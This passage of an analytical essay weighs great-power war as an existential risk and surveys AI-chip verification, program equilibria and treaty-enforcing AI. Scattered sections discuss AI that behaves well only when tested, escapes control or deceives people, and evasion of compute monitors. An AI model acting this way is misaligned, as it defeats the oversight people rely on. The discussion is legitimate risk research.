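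According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), most studies agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cause severe cooling. They disagree about whether much soot would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected disastrous cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross attributes much of this split to institutional interests, since nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal and so weaken the case for being able to launch one. Those interests may explain the split, but they aren't evidence about how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

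Some of the other environmental effects are much easier to survive. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines damage to the ozone layer in simulations with 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot. Even the smaller amount, from a war between India and Pakistan, would lead to thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, some as much as a century later. This would seriously harm people far from the war, but it would not threaten the species.

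Even the pessimistic side of the debate therefore gives little reason to expect cold and famine alone to cause extinction. All the National Academies scenarios involve detonations in the Northern Hemisphere, and the effects on farming would vary by region. People would also adapt. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes research on foods that could replace part of the lost harvest, though it calls for better evidence from field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions. Such measures could save billions of lives. Extinction would require every surviving community to die out, including those with the best land and the largest stores.

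### Whether AI-designed weapons change the figures

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers led by Michael Vermeer examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They did not examine whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

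For nuclear war, RAND researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer gives the reasons in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The warheads are also too few to irradiate all of the world's farmland.

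This is strong evidence against a direct nuclear route to extinction. A war between the United States and China would involve fewer than half of the world's warheads, and both governments would aim them to win the war or punish the enemy. If an attacker who had every warhead and wanted to kill everyone would probably fail, two governments that want their own people to survive are even less likely to cause extinction by accident.

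The finding applies only to today's arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agrees that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but says in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might. One commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* notes that the world could now afford far more warheads than it had in the Cold War. The United States spent about a tenth of its economy on the military in the 1950s and 1960s, but about a thirtieth more recently. If AI made the economy ten times larger and an arms race brought back the old share, the military budget would be about 30 times what it is now. Larger arsenals would take time to build, so they matter more for a war late in the century than for one in the next few years.

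Pathogens are a more plausible threat. Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of them that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. Infecting people who isolate themselves would be harder. A disease that kills 99.99% of those it infects would leave about 800,000 survivors if it infected everyone, but about 400 million if it missed 5% of the population. Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population.

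War gives governments reasons to build biological weapons. AI could make these weapons cheaper, and a state might see them as a substitute for a nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union kept developing them for decades after signing the 1972 treaty that bans them. A government facing total defeat might also release a pathogen in desperation. But Vermeer's team thought extinction would require hunting down the last isolated communities, and neither side would have any reason to do that. A few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases could also heat the Earth enough to make it uninhabitable, but making them in secret would not help anyone win a war.

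A combination of weapons would be more dangerous than one type alone. The RAND team noted that a pathogen would not have to be over 99% lethal to cause extinction if nuclear strikes also hit the surviving population centers. Even so, the team thought extinction was implausible unless someone deliberately tried to cause it.

AI-designed weapons would therefore raise the likely death toll of a war much more than the chance of extinction. If AI made the risks from biological weapons, military AI and future weapons each ten times as large, Clare's total would rise from 0.025% to 0.16%, which is still within the range Clare gives.

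The exception is a weapon that stops obeying the people who deployed it. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI which had taken control would not have to kill everyone at once. It could order some people to kill others, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to the argument that humans are too numerous and scattered to wipe out. But it depends on the AI first taking control, and RAND's list of requirements shows how much that would involve: the aim of causing extinction, access to the necessary physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running without humans.

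### Great-power war as a risk factor

War could contribute to extinction even if its weapons never came close to killing everyone. That would make it an existential risk factor. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord measures such a factor's contribution by comparing the risk we face now with the risk we would face if the factor were as low as possible:

contribution = risk now − risk without the factor.

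Ord estimates that about a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other. Since he puts the total risk at about one in six, great-power war contributes roughly 1.7 percentage points, which is more than he assigns to nuclear war, climate change or any natural disaster.

This is one person's informed guess, and it has a weakness as a guide to funding. If we learned that no great-power war was coming, we could infer that relations between the great powers were probably good, which would reduce risk in other ways too. Preventing one war would not necessarily bring those benefits. A government that avoided a war over Taiwan by threatening terrible retaliation might remain just as hostile and just as eager to win the AI race.

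The next table divides each of the main estimates by Clare's 45% chance of a great-power war this century to get a rough probability that such a war leads to an existential catastrophe (*e*).

| Estimate | Risk this century | Risk per great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo, from past wars only | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 90 billion |
| Clare, extinction-level war | 0.025% to 1% | 0.06% to 2% |
| Clare, all serious long-term damage from the war itself | 0.05% to 2% | 0.1% to 4% |
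| Ord, including indirect effects | 1.7% | 4% |

The last row is probably too high for this purpose, because some of Ord's 1.7 points come from rivalry that never leads to war. Even so, every figure in the table is below the invented 5% used for *e* in the opening example. If the true value is 0.5%, which is well within Clare's range, that example overstated the benefit of preventing war by a factor of ten.

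### How rivalry could weaken control of AI

The largest indirect danger is probably that rivalry or war would lead people to build advanced AI less carefully. In the guide, Clare argues that high international tension makes other dangers worse even without fighting. During the Cold War, for example, the number of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986.

Haste is the simplest mechanism. Suppose a government could deploy a powerful AI system now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it, or test it for six more months and cut the chance to 5%. During those months, there is a 20% chance that its rival finishes first. If the government considers a rival's victory half as bad as losing control of AI, waiting has an expected cost of

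0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14,

compared with 0.10 for deploying now, so it deploys. If relations were better and it considered the rival's victory only a tenth as bad, the cost of waiting would be 0.06, and it would finish the tests. The technology is identical in both cases. Tension alone has doubled the chance of losing control.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. If an American laboratory discovered that its model behaved well only during tests, a Chinese laboratory might benefit greatly from knowing how it found out. In a tense rivalry, the Americans would be reluctant to explain, since doing so could reveal how their system works or help the Chinese fix their own. Governments would probably also give fewer outside researchers access to the most capable systems. During a war, governments might put those systems in charge of weapons and supply networks before anyone had tested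 them properly.

Rivalry also makes agreements harder to reach. In 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States over Taiwan, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the ban on biological weapons. Rivalry could similarly obstruct an agreement to pause dangerous AI training, and a war would probably end any talks already under way.

War could also reduce AI risk for a while. Fighting over Taiwan might destroy factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, and attacks on data centers could delay the largest projects by years. Researchers might use some of that time to study safety. But a wartime government would probably use much of its remaining computing power for weapons, and it might rebuild under even greater pressure to hurry. The net effect is uncertain but seems more likely to be harmful.

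Much of this danger comes from rivalry rather than war. Preventing a war over AI would remove the dangers that the war would add, such as rushed deployment and the collapse of talks, but most of the pressure to race would remain. Research that helped the two countries trust each other's promises could reduce both the danger from war and the pressure to race, so counting only its effect on war might understate its value.

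### What survivors would face

A war could also leave humanity alive but too weak to survive the next disaster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that modern food, water, energy and financial systems depend closely on one another and have little spare capacity. Even a limited nuclear exchange could cause these systems to fail far from any explosion and overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

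Humanity could survive the collapse of civilization. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.999% of the world's eight billion people to leave fewer than 100,000. Clare expects that survivors would live in several separate groups, only one of which would have to rebuild, and that they would have books, tools and ruins to learn from. People built the first industrial civilization without the remains of an earlier one to guide them. Clare guesses that humanity would eventually recover.

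But recovery could take a long time, and the RAND team warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic research, notes that some natural disasters of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened today. If survivors needed 1,000 years to rebuild and faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, their total risk would be about 1%. If one great-power war in ten caused a collapse that severe, this route would add 0.1 percentage points to *e*. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the risk during recovery could matter about as much as the direct risks in Clare's sum.

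A slower recovery is one long-term danger. Survivors might also rebuild under worse institutions, or develop advanced AI a second time with less wealth and less trust. Nobody has a good way to estimate these effects.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Suppose the United States and China go to war, each gives AI systems control of its weapons, and those systems escape control and kill everyone. A researcher who studies war could reasonably count this as extinction from war, and an AI safety researcher could count it as extinction from AI. Adding their estimates would count the same deaths twice.

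Common descriptions of AI risk make this easy to miss. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)" as a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. None of these meanings excludes a catastrophe that began with a war. Clare and Grilo also separate war risk from AI risk differently. Clare's sum of the risks from different weapons includes a share for AI, but Grilo would count an AI that killed everyone as AI risk, which makes Grilo's estimate for war lower.

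Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, including one percentage point that exists only because war makes people careless with AI. Suppose war also has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction in other ways. If these outcomes never happen together, the total risk is 10.5%. Adding the war-related point to the 10% would count it twice and give 11.5%. A program that prevented all great-power war should still get credit for the full 1.5 points, because the total would fall by that much.

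The overlapping point also depends on how well AI safety research goes. If better alignment techniques halved the chance that a rushed system escapes control, war would add only half a point through AI, and preventing war would reduce the risk by 1 point instead of 1.5. So someone who expects these techniques to succeed should use a lower *e* than someone who expects them to fail.

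## What technical research offers against the causes of war

Research can lower the chance of a war between the United States and China only by addressing one of its potential causes. Better training and testing might make AI advice less aggressive, but they would not help two well-advised governments that cannot believe each other's claims (the private information problem) or rely on each other's promises (the commitment problem). Work on these two problems ranges from proofs about idealized agents to a sensor clamped onto a real AI chip. Most of the practical work addresses private information, while work on commitment, which is probably the greater danger with AI, consists mainly of theorems and proposals.

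### A war caused by private information

Suppose country A is bargaining with country B over something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. A would win with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong. Only B knows whether it is weak or strong. On average, a weak B would get 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, and a strong B would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

A can make one offer:

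- If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9. A strong B fights, and A gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.
- If A offers 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.5.

Let *k* be the probability that B is weak. The low offer is better for A when

0.9*k* + 0.3(1 − *k*) > 0.5,

which means when *k* is above one in three. A then gambles on the low offer and ends up fighting if B is strong. If *k* is 60%, for example, A gets 0.66 on average from the gamble, and the chance of war is 40%. Neither country has made a mistake.

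A strong B cannot prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement to get 0.5 instead of 0.1. The same problem limits what better communication can do. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel would let one government explain quickly that a drone collision was an accident, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe it.

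An expensive display of force would not help either if it cost a weak B as much as a strong one. A would never offer more than 0.7, since it can get 0.3 by fighting a strong B. Avoiding war is therefore worth at most 0.2 to a strong B, while passing for strong is worth at least 0.4 to a weak B, so a weak B would pay for any display that a strong B would.

Verified disclosure would prevent this war. If A's inspectors could measure B's strength, A would offer 0.1 to a weak B and 0.5, or slightly more, to a strong one, and B would accept in both cases. A's average result would rise from 0.66 to about 0.74. Inspections could even be voluntary, because a strong B would have a reason to invite the inspectors, and A could conclude that a B that refused was weak.

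### When an inspection reveals too much

B might have good reasons to refuse an inspection even if it is strong. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which inspectors who measure B's army also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Before the inspection, A would not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong site than it would gain by hitting the right one. The inspection removes that risk by showing A which site to hit.

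Suppose a strike on the weak point would reduce B's payoff by 0.25. Even with A's most generous offer, a strong B that let the inspectors in would get 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. It gets 0.5 by keeping its secret and fighting, so it refuses. A can then no longer infer from a refusal that B is weak, and the war happens although B could have proved its strength.

The solution in the paper is conditional disclosure. Each country commits in advance to a device, such as a computer program, that controls what it reveals and what it does next. With two countries, the devices work like this:

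1. Each device checks whether the other is set to disclose its country's information and carry out an agreed deal. In this example, the deal would include a promise not to strike the weak point.
2. If both are, they exchange the information and carry out the deal.
3. If one is not, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it instead, for example by fighting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could get while being punished. An outcome is supported if no side could gain by changing only its own device. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A strong B can safely admit the inspectors because A has already bound itself not to exploit what they find.

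The theorem describes an ideal case, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack both the transparency and the ability to make commitments that it requires. Sharing a program's code might also reveal the secret the program is supposed to protect. One remedy they suggest is a secure box in which copies of two AI agents read each other's full code and report only the agreed results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would erase its own contents.

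Agents from different developers might also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible commitments. American and Chinese military developers are unlikely to do this planning together while their governments are hostile to each other.

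The theorem also assumes that a country can prove what it discloses. That is a large assumption for secrets about a submarine fleet or an AI project, so the theory depends on practical ways to verify disclosures.

### Checking what a rival's AI chips are doing

Verification could help with AI even if it revealed nothing about either country's armed forces. If each government preferred to hold back from building superintelligence as long as the other did too, each would mainly need evidence that the other was holding back.

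Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the operator said it was. They would also have to rule out undeclared work, both in known data centers and in hidden ones. The report describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

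- security features inside chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

States could start using the last three with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%. If only 50 know, it is about 22%, so an AI project that needed fewer people would be easier to hide.

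The other three methods need more research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until that research makes substantial progress. They note that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to break them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a prototype power sensor that measures the electric current drawn by a single AI chip. The detector learned only from permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between permitted work and forbidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, but it also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

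That false-alarm rate would be excellent for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine evidence from many chips. A dishonest operator could also hide forbidden training by running it while inspectors were recording examples of permitted work. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 clean samples completely hid one kind of forbidden training.

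Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check a data center without showing the inspector its contents. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change but do not reveal the data. The process would have three main steps:

1. Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world compute hashes of the traffic and send them to the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
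2. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
3. The data go to a secure facility that checks whether the work followed the rules, without showing the data to the inspector.

The number of checks need not grow with the size of the data center. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

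This is so far only a design. It is meant to stop an operator from smuggling out the results of secret work, but it does not directly stop the work. It also needs guards or other physical monitoring to rule out unrecorded connections, and a facility that can repeat AI computations precisely enough to check them. Still, Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. A donor could fund that without waiting for a treaty.

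*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, shows how governments might use such tools. It would let a monitoring body limit how fast chips can exchange data, to help separate permitted use of existing models from forbidden training. It would also fund research on better monitoring.

Hidden data centers remain a serious gap in verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that finding them would be difficult and recommends tracking chips instead. It also warns that it may be very hard to build verification methods that highly capable AI could not defeat. The methods might therefore become less reliable when cheating would have the greatest consequences.

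Even perfect monitoring of chips would leave some private information hidden. It could show that China had not trained a model above an agreed size, but not whether China would fight over Taiwan. A better algorithm might also produce a dangerous model within the limit. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that would prevent the danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Why arms control suits AI badly

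Some researchers doubt that governments would ever accept such inspections. In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument depends on two properties of AI:

- Civilian and military uses look almost the same. The software that plans deliveries for a company might also coordinate drones in a battle, so inspectors would have to look closely to tell which it was doing.
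- AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who looked that closely could learn trade secrets, training data and military weaknesses that had nothing to do with the agreement.

Nuclear inspections worked better because nuclear technology is mostly confined to special facilities. An inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. With AI, a government has the same problem as country B and its weak point, but on a much larger scale, so it may refuse an inspection even if it intends to keep the agreement.

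This is a strong argument against inspectors who can read everything, but a weaker one against methods like Cankaya and colleagues' design, which is meant to show that an operator has followed the rules while revealing as little else as possible. A limit on all very large training runs would also avoid the need to separate military from civilian AI, but governments would find it harder to accept because it would restrict valuable commercial work too.

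Vaynman and Volpe instead suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI visibly distinct, for example by giving it separate hardware or special safety procedures. They point out that governments have created such distinctions before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets were still above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

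The cartel would make ordinary AI-enabled weapons easier to count and limit. It would do much less to reduce the risk of preventive war, because the feared shift in power could come from a general-purpose system that began as a civilian product. Vaynman and Volpe expect neither country to get far ahead and breakthroughs to remain fairly public. The motive for preventive war would then already be weak, but if they are wrong, distinctive military hardware would not reassure the country that was falling behind.

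### How reliable a promise has to be

Better information alone would not have stopped the preventive war in the earlier example, because neither country was uncertain about the other. The declining country could get 0.35 by fighting immediately and at most 0.10 by waiting.

Suppose some technology could guarantee the declining state a share *s* of the 0.90 that accrues after its rival's breakthrough. It would then have no reason to attack if

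0.10 + 0.90*s* ≥ 0.35,

so *s* would have to be at least about 0.28. The rival should want to offer this guarantee. It would also get only 0.35 from a war, so it would do better by guaranteeing any share up to about 0.61.

The guarantee does not have to be perfect. Suppose the promised share is 0.4, the guarantee holds with probability *g*, and the declining state gets nothing more if it fails. Peace then requires

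0.10 + 0.90 × 0.4 × *g* ≥ 0.35,

so *g* must be at least about 0.7. A more generous promise can make up for lower reliability: with a share of 0.6, *g* would only have to be about 0.46. A costlier war has a similar effect. If war cost each side 0.30 instead of 0.15, a promised share of 0.4 would keep the peace with *g* as low as 0.28.

A flawed method of keeping promises could therefore still prevent a war. But *g* represents how much the declining state's leaders trust the guarantee, and they have to trust it before the breakthrough. A method that arrived with superintelligence might come too late, and one that only a few mathematicians understood might not persuade them.

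### Programs that read each other's code

One way to make a promise credible is to hand the decision to a computer program that the other side can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

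Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the players can cooperate by each submitting a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both submit it, the programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

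Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it would not cooperate with a copy of itself that had one extra space in its code. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, found a more flexible rule in 2019. His program cooperates automatically with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does.

The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average. A program that always defected would sometimes benefit from unconditional cooperation, but it would average only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) relates this kind of program to repeated games, in which players can respond to what others did in the previous round.

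DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Oesterheld's method to players with private information. If their program cooperates unconditionally with 1% probability, no one can gain more than about 2% of the game's largest payoff by cheating. This lets countries use conditional disclosure without all submitting the same code.

Experimental results are more mixed than the theoretical ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play such games by writing programs that their opponents could read. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies. The other side therefore needs to understand what the code will do, as well as have access to it.

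That would be much harder with a modern AI model than with a few lines of code. A model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can identify a commitment by reading them, as a programmer can by reading Tennenholtz's rule.

Program equilibrium would help prevent a preventive war only if something else stopped a powerful government from changing its mind. Suppose the rising country put a program in charge of the wealth from its breakthrough and designed it to give the declining country 40%. The declining country would have to know that this program, not a hidden one, would really be in control, and that the rising country could not replace it later. The theorems assume both, although the fear of such a replacement is what causes the war.

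### Safe Pareto improvements

Even countries that could make binding promises might not agree on what to promise. In a crisis over Taiwan, each government might expect the other to back down and so reject any compromise short of victory. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the bargaining that leaves nobody worse off, whoever would have won without it.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the example of choosing whether to give Alice and Bob $5 each or let them play Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. A player gains by daring if the other swerves, but the result is disastrous if both dare. Whether the $5 is better for both depends on how they would have played, and they may disagree about how they would have played.

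Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct a substitute game that avoids the question. The players first commit to actions and payments that depend on tokens, such as words on slips of paper, and then choose their tokens. The table gives the payoffs to player 1 and player 2.

| Choices | Original game | Substitute game |
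|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the substitute game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling leaves each player with the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If both players therefore choose as they would have in the original game, at least one does better and neither does worse.

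The improvement comes from options that the players would not use without a commitment. In this example, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would never concede without compensation. But if player 1 dares and player 2 swerves when they play with the tokens, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 transfers 3 in return, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3.

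If both players dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the original disaster and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve instead. If the disaster were nuclear war, this would cut its probability by more than half in the cases where both countries refused to back down. A donor concerned only with extinction could value that as much as someone with a suffering-focused view. But a government that lost the lottery would have to go through with the war, and if the lottery avoided war, a government that feared being exploited would have to trust its rival to stand down. It is hard to imagine either government keeping such a commitment without some outside force.

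Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often these improvements exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven sizes, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make agreeing on one harder, since each player could ask for a larger share of the gains. The method can therefore replace a dangerous dispute with a less dangerous one, but does not remove the need to bargain. It also assumes that payments lose no value and that nobody runs out of money, but few governments could compensate a rival for giving up Taiwan.

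Other work tries to require weaker commitments from the players. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the other side can check only afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that renegotiate, so that they can replace a bad result with one that is better for both sides. These theoretical advances would matter most if AI systems did the bargaining, but they do not yet show that two real systems from different developers could use such methods in a crisis.

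### AI systems that keep or enforce treaties

AI itself might enforce a treaty between the two countries. In the weaker version, each country would build its AI systems to comply with it even if a later government ordered them not to. In the stronger version, both countries would give an AI system enough power to punish either one for cheating.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative online essay, argues for the stronger version. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. It credits the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps.

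Citizens can rely on contracts because a state punishes people who break them. The American states gave a federal government this role over themselves, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution with the weapons it would need to police them. The essay suggests that people might trust an AI to police great powers if they had strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. Rivals could train the system together, inspect it, and keep it in joint custody. Small agreements might then grow into a permanent settlement that took military power out of their competition.

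This could fail in two ways, according to the essay. Governments might forbid their AI systems to bargain, though the essay predicts that leaders would find ways around such a ban. The more serious problem is that every method of checking the enforcer would itself need checking. Someone might sabotage the training in a way that neither side's inspectors could find. The essay argues that the parties need only enough assurance to prefer the deal to the alternative. In the preventive-war example, a guarantee with a 70% chance of holding was enough.

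A reader of the essay objected that rising stakes could instead make the prospect of losing intolerable, so that the rivalry "ends in fire", and asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one country taking everything. The essay does not settle this question. According to the essay, faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, and one country might gain a decisive advantage while the others were still working out how to build and check an enforcer.

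I think this timing problem is the proposal's weakest point. The declining state needs a guarantee before its rival's breakthrough, but an AI that could safely police two nuclear powers might not be possible without that breakthrough. Simpler systems that enforced narrow agreements, such as a limit on the number of chips in use, could be ready sooner.

An enforcer could also be more dangerous than the wars it prevented. Suppose there is a 45% chance of a great-power war this century, and each such war has a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Preventing these wars would lower existential risk by about 0.2 percentage points. An AI in control of the world's most powerful weapons would therefore reduce existential risk overall only if its own chance of causing such a catastrophe were below about 0.2%. Another danger raised in the essay is that a permanent settlement could preserve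 the aims of whoever held power when it began. If the AI systems served political leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement last.

### Tools for negotiation and mediation

Governments could use more modest AI tools much sooner. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) describes systems that forecast conflict, support online negotiations, analyze the background to a dispute and simulate possible talks. These could help mediators hear from more people and understand their grievances. Mathen and Sharma also warn that the tools may repeat biases in their data, give advice that nobody can explain, and serve the interests of whichever side controls them.

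A tool that suggests compromises would help if two governments had overlooked a deal. It would not solve the problem of the strong and weak rivals, because a weak B would lie to an AI mediator just as it would lie to A. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even in a simple sale between a buyer and a seller, private information can make it impossible to design a bargaining process that always reaches an efficient result. Better mediation cannot overcome that limit unless it also gives the parties a way to prove what they say.

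There is little evidence that AI negotiators avoid breakdowns better than people. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an AI agent trained to get good deals failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that imitated human negotiators. That system is far behind today's models, but much newer models in Payne's nuclear crisis games never chose an option that involved a concession. An AI that bargains hard for one side may give poor advice on keeping the peace, so developers would have to test mediation tools on both how often talks fail and how good the deals are.

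### What governments would have to hand over

The methods differ greatly in how much control they would take from human officials.

| Method | Current state | Decisions handed to AI or another automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips and data centers | Small prototypes and designs | None |
| Making military AI distinct | Proposal | None |
| Conditional disclosure | Theorem | What to reveal and how to respond |
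| Program equilibrium | Theorems, with some experiments on language models | Whether to cooperate |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Theorems and computer simulations | Actions and payments after bargaining |
| Treaty-keeping AI | Proposal | Whether to carry out orders that break a treaty |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | Proposal | Punishment, including control of weapons |
| Negotiation and mediation tools | Working tools, with little evidence for great-power crises | None if they only advise |

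In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A binding program can solve a commitment problem only if officials cannot overrule it later, which is very hard to reconcile with keeping humans in charge, although officials might argue that they remain in charge if they approve the program in advance. Monitoring avoids this conflict, because inspectors can report what they find and leave the response to their governments.

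## Whether the research would change what states do

A method that works in theory will prevent a war only if it changes a decision that would otherwise have led to one. The method might not be needed, because AI systems might avoid the war without it or ordinary alignment research might be enough. Political leaders might also make the decision themselves and never use the method.

### Two conditions for the research to matter

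In 2022, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk set out two conditions for technical research on AI conflict to make a difference:

1. Capable AI systems do not always avoid conflict by themselves, even when it is costly.
2. Intent alignment is either not enough to prevent the conflict or not necessary for reducing it.

Cooperative AI research would be unnecessary if AI systems would reliably settle their disputes without it. If intent alignment were necessary to reduce conflict and sufficient to prevent every war that people would regret, a donor should fund alignment research instead.

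The conditions apply to what the Center calls unendorsed conflict, which AI systems cause through decisions that none of the people they work for would approve of after careful thought.

AI systems might fight a destructive war because they see no alternative that all of them would prefer, for example if one system values its rival's losses for their own sake. They might also be able to fight but unable to prove what they know or commit to a deal.

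Aligned systems could still cause a war that nobody endorses in at least three ways:

- **They lock in a bad way of bargaining.** Suppose two governments let AI systems negotiate over a dispute, and each system has committed itself to accept no less than 60% of what is at stake. The demands add up to 120%, so no deal is possible, and the governments may discover this too late to undo the commitments.
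- **They change what people want.** An AI adviser that describes every concession as weakness could gradually make officials more willing to fight, although nobody designed it to do so.
- **They lose their overseers.** If an earlier disaster killed the leaders or cut them off, the systems might keep acting on a mistaken idea of what those leaders wanted.

The loss of overseers matters especially for the risk of extinction. One reason to doubt that a war would kill everyone is that nearly all leaders would want to stop long before then. Automated forces that kept fighting after losing contact with their leaders would remove that safeguard. This would raise *e*, the chance that a war ends in an existential catastrophe, more than it would raise the chance of war.

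### What remains if alignment has failed

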